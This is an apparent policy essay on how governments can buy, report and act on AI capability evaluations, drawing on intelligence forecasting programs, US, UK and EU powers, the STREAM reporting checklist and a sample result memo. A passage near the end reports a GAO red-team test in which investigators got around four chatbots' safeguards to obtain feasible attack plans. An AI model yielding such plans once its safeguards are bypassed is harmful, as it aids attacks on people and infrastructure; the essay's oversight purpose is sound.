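Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to people who had served as ambassador or national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers asked each how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programs, then sorted the answers by the barrier they implied. One answer could count toward several barriers.

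| Barrier | Interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 of 25 (60%) | No agency had the job of spreading new methods; forecasts ignored rank and left a record of analysts' mistakes |
| Little demand for probabilities | 14 of 25 (56%) | Few big decisions depended on whether a chance was 20 or 40 percent; the numbers came without reasons |
| Lack of knowledge | 12 of 25 (48%) | Analysts and policymakers didn't know how accurate the forecasts were |
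| Difficulty of use | 2 of 25 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time to try a new system |
| Unclear methods | 2 of 25 (8%) | People distrusted forecasts whose methods they couldn't follow |

On the first barrier, one interviewee said that in government, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." On the second, another thought the designers had made analysis more accurate but not more useful. On the third, an analyst who had not used the forecasting platforms admitted having thought they were for bored colleagues without a real job.

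The counts for the top three barriers differ by only three people, so their order means little. The interviewees came from the researchers' contacts and referrals, and all already knew about the market or ACE, so the study probably understates how many analysts had never heard of either. Officials may also be wrong about what the barriers are. For example, Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which precise probabilities did influence national security professionals, so policymakers may have more use for numbers than the interviewees thought.

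### What might have helped

Most of the interviewees who blamed a lack of demand thought a single senior sponsor could fix it, preferably one who controls money. If a senior official asks to see the crowd's forecast, analysts have a reason to include it. One interviewee suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief. Another thought a few stories about forecasts that changed decisions would persuade more analysts than any accuracy study.

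Sixty percent of respondents said analysts should have to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would follow the rule only as a formality. Ten people chose the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to run such a system, and eight chose the National Intelligence Council, although the council had already given up the market once. Samotin and colleagues favor a new office under the director to manage such tools for all the agencies.

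Horowitz had worked on the problem before in *Keeping Score* (2021), a white paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A follow-up by Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, reported that the National Intelligence Council planned to pilot a crowd forecasting platform again. But a later proposal, *Collaborative Intelligence*, urged an incoming administration to resume the work, which suggests that the pilot had not become routine. The proposal recommended that a federally funded research center, such as one run by MITRE or RAND, develop the next version.

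IARPA already had a rule that should have prevented much of this. According to IARPA's *ACE Program*, the office that ran the tournament involves potential transition partners in its programs at every stage, "beginning with the definition of success." The programs are also supposed to earn analysts' trust by explaining the reasoning behind their results. But one interviewee complained that neither ACE nor the market systematically combined forecasters' reasons.

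There is little public evidence that involving future users early leads to adoption. ACE is a discouraging case, though it doesn't show what would have happened without the rule. A simple comparison between programs could also mislead, because the programs that attract users early may be ones they would have adopted anyway. IARPA could learn more by recording who agreed to use each program's results, what they promised to do, and whether they did it.

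A buyer of AI evaluations should still involve users early, because doing so costs little and otherwise the buyer has to guess what they need. But it should ask users what they would do with the results, not only whether they are interested. Before signing the contract, the buyer could show the responsible official two hypothetical results, such as a model that gains control of 10 percent of test networks and one that gains control of 50 percent. If the official would do the same thing in both cases, the evaluation may not be worth buying.

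The buyer also has to plan for someone to run the test on new models after the supplier leaves, with the staff, computing and budget to do it. A promise to "consider" taking over the test is too weak, since the National Intelligence Council took over the market and still gave it back.

### Who can act on a result

After a dangerous result, the developer or the government could delay the model's release, add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or penalize a company that breaks the rules.

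| Action | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or stop a release | The developer, which can first offer the model for government testing | The developer | The developer; the European Commission can request a withdrawal or recall |
| Add safeguards | The developer | The developer, sometimes with AISI's help | The developer; the Commission can request measures after an evaluation |
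| Limit who may use the model | The developer; the Commerce Department can restrict foreign users through export controls | The developer | The developer; the Commission can request restrictions |
| Penalize a company | The Commerce Department, for breaking export controls | AISI has no such power | The Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

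The US government's powers are the hardest to predict. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It gradually restored access after negotiations. An evaluator that recommends an action should therefore check whether the developer can carry it out as intended.

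The government's own testing center seems to have had little influence on that order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and that the center's head was briefed on the model's capabilities. But it attributes the decision mainly to a struggle for influence among senior officials, a former presidential adviser and business leaders. If this account is right, a better test would have made little difference, though outsiders can't easily check it because the discussions were private.

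It is also unclear who should receive an evaluator's results. In August 2026, U.S. senators wrote to six officials with questions about access to advanced models: the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and the president's director of science policy. According to CyberScoop, the senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but warned that even justified interventions can do harm if the process is opaque or unpredictable.

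The center's chain of command is just as confusing. Reuters relayed a report that the commerce secretary had asked the science and cyber directors to help manage the center. A contract with the center should therefore name the office that will receive results and a backup in case that office moves or closes.

Britain's AISI is not a regulator and can't order developers to do anything, so it has to persuade them or ministers to act. Persuasion can be fast when a developer is willing. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without them, and that the two worked together to prevent biological misuse. AISI's results could go straight to the engineers who could fix any problems AISI found.

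The European Commission has the clearest powers to act on evaluation results. Under the AI Act, it can request safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level, and it can fine a company that does not comply. A consortium that tests models for the Commission should write its reports with that threshold for requesting safeguards in mind. A high score on a chemistry benchmark would not meet it unless the report also explained how the model's skill could lead to harm on that scale.

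### What the report must contain

A result is also useless if nobody can judge it. The most detailed public guide to reporting results is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' published model reports, but most of it would also work for a hacking test. A buyer could make following it a condition of payment.

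The checklist has six parts. The examples below apply them to the water ministry's test, in which a model tries to take over simulated water companies.

| Part | What the report must explain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The harm in question, and which results would confirm or rule out the capability | A criminal takes over a small water company; the ministry acts at 30 percent |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of tasks, with quality checks and grading | 60 networks; success means retrieving a string from the control server |
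| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Safeguards off; eight hours and $500 of computing per network |
| Performance | Typical and best results, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions | One run per network, plus a smaller test with safeguards on |
| Baseline | Human performance, or another comparison and the reason for choosing it | The best downloadable model, tested with equal effort |
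| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, near-term predictions, time for review and disagreements | The ministry has five days to review the result; a second evaluator objects to some runs |

The elicitation part matters most when a score is low, because the cause could be a weak model, a careless evaluator or effective safeguards, and each calls for a different response. If safeguards alone kept the score low, for example, the government should find out how easily criminals could get around them.

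Buyers can easily overlook review time. Suppose a developer gives a government 30 days with a model, and the evaluator needs 22 days for testing and three to write the report. Officials then have five days to understand the result, question the evaluator and decide what to do, or no time if testing runs a week late. The buyer should set the report date first and plan the tests backward from it.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a supplier could meet the standard by disclosing every detail of a badly designed test. The checklist also does not require the report to name an official who should act or a date for the decision, so the buyer has to add both.

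### What to publish

Some details in a full report could help an attacker. STREAM proposes leaving them out of the public version, giving them to an independent third party, and publishing that party's statement about what it read. It suggests that a government AI institute could serve as the third party.

In the United States, the obvious candidate has stopped publishing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 10 June 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told the center, then called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on leading models. By November, the Associated Press was reporting as fact that the center had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

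Members of both parties have objected. On 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the science and cyber directors about the reported halt (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing the center's research where possible would help the companies that build models and benchmarks (Budd, 2026). In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked why the center had also stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

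The White House has been just as reluctant to publish its testing rules. It finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

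Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed report can show criminals which model to use and which prompts get past its safeguards. But criminals can often find the best model by trying several, so hiding every score may give little protection. Hiding them also leaves water companies, hospitals and foreign customers without a warning.

Not publishing results also makes it harder to show that they are honest. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the White House could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right. A short public summary of each result would let outsiders notice if findings suddenly became milder or stopped.

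Another US government body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has published such a summary. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, two using explosives and two targeting the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered the safeguards every time but got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

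GAO published this finding on 18 November without the details that would help an attacker. It did not disclose which platform produced which plan, and it redacted specific results and information about the models, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It shared its findings with the companies when they asked. The companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

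The result shows that the safeguards could fail, which is probably what Congress most needed to know. But GAO ran the experiment only once per platform. One success in one run is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5 percent, so even a reader who knew the platforms' names couldn't tell from these tests which was safest. GAO also found that the information was not new. The main danger it describes is speed, since the platforms put together in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months. To measure how much time the platforms save, GAO would need a second group of investigators who had only a search engine.

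The public also waited about seven months for the result, long enough for the companies to replace the models. A government should send dangerous findings to the developer at once, without waiting for a request, and publish a summary after a short fixed delay. The summary should give the model's name and version, the number of runs, the success rate with its margin of error, and the action taken. The prompts, tasks and logs should go only to people who need them to fix the problem or check the work.

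### A result memo

The official who has to act will rarely read the full report. The evaluator should therefore also write a memo of about one page. Suppose the water ministry's supplier has tested a new model on all 60 networks and finished on 1 March:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to warn water companies and ask the developer to restrict help with hacking |
| Finding | The new model took over 27 of 60 simulated companies (45 percent). The best downloadable model took over 9 (15 percent). |
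| Uncertainty | On networks like these, the new model's true success rate is probably between 33 and 58 percent. The gap between the models is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 16. |
| Threshold | The ministry agreed in advance to act at 30 percent, if the measured gap was at least 15 points. The result meets both conditions. |
| Limits | The networks had no security staff. The test does not cover large water companies. |
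| Disagreement | A second evaluator attributes five of the new model's takeovers to a setup error. Without them, its success rate is 37 percent and the gap is 22 points. |
| Responsible officials | The ministry's director of water security sends the warning. The head of the national AI testing body contacts the developer. |
| Deadline | The warning goes out by 5 March. The developer answers by 12 March. |
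| If nobody decides | The ministry sends the warning on 5 March anyway. |

The memo opens with the decision because some readers will stop after the first line. It gives the disagreement in numbers so the director can see that the objection doesn't change which rule applies. The objection does weaken the evidence, because with only 22 takeovers the true rate could be below 30 percent. The director might reasonably send the warning at once and ask for more runs before anyone puts heavy pressure on the developer.

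Each action has one named official with the power to take it. The ministry can warn water companies itself, but who makes the request to the developer depends on the country. In Britain, AISI would make the request but could not compel the developer to comply. In the European Union, the ministry would send the evidence to the Commission's AI Office, which could follow up with a formal request. In the United States, the testing center could make the request, but only the Commerce Department could order limits on foreign access.

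The automatic warning keeps a busy or nervous official from blocking the result by doing nothing. Acting automatically is reasonable here because a false alarm takes up only some staff time at water companies. It would be a bad rule for suspending a model that millions of people use. For steps that disruptive, the ministry should require a person to decide, and the question should go to that person's superior if the deadline passes without a decision.

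The director should also answer the memo in writing and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Interviewees in the forecasting study supported a similar rule for analysts who disagreed with the crowd. After a year or two, the ministry could compare its memos with the answers. If ten evaluations in a row have changed nothing, it should ask the officials what they need to know and stop paying for tests that don't provide that information.
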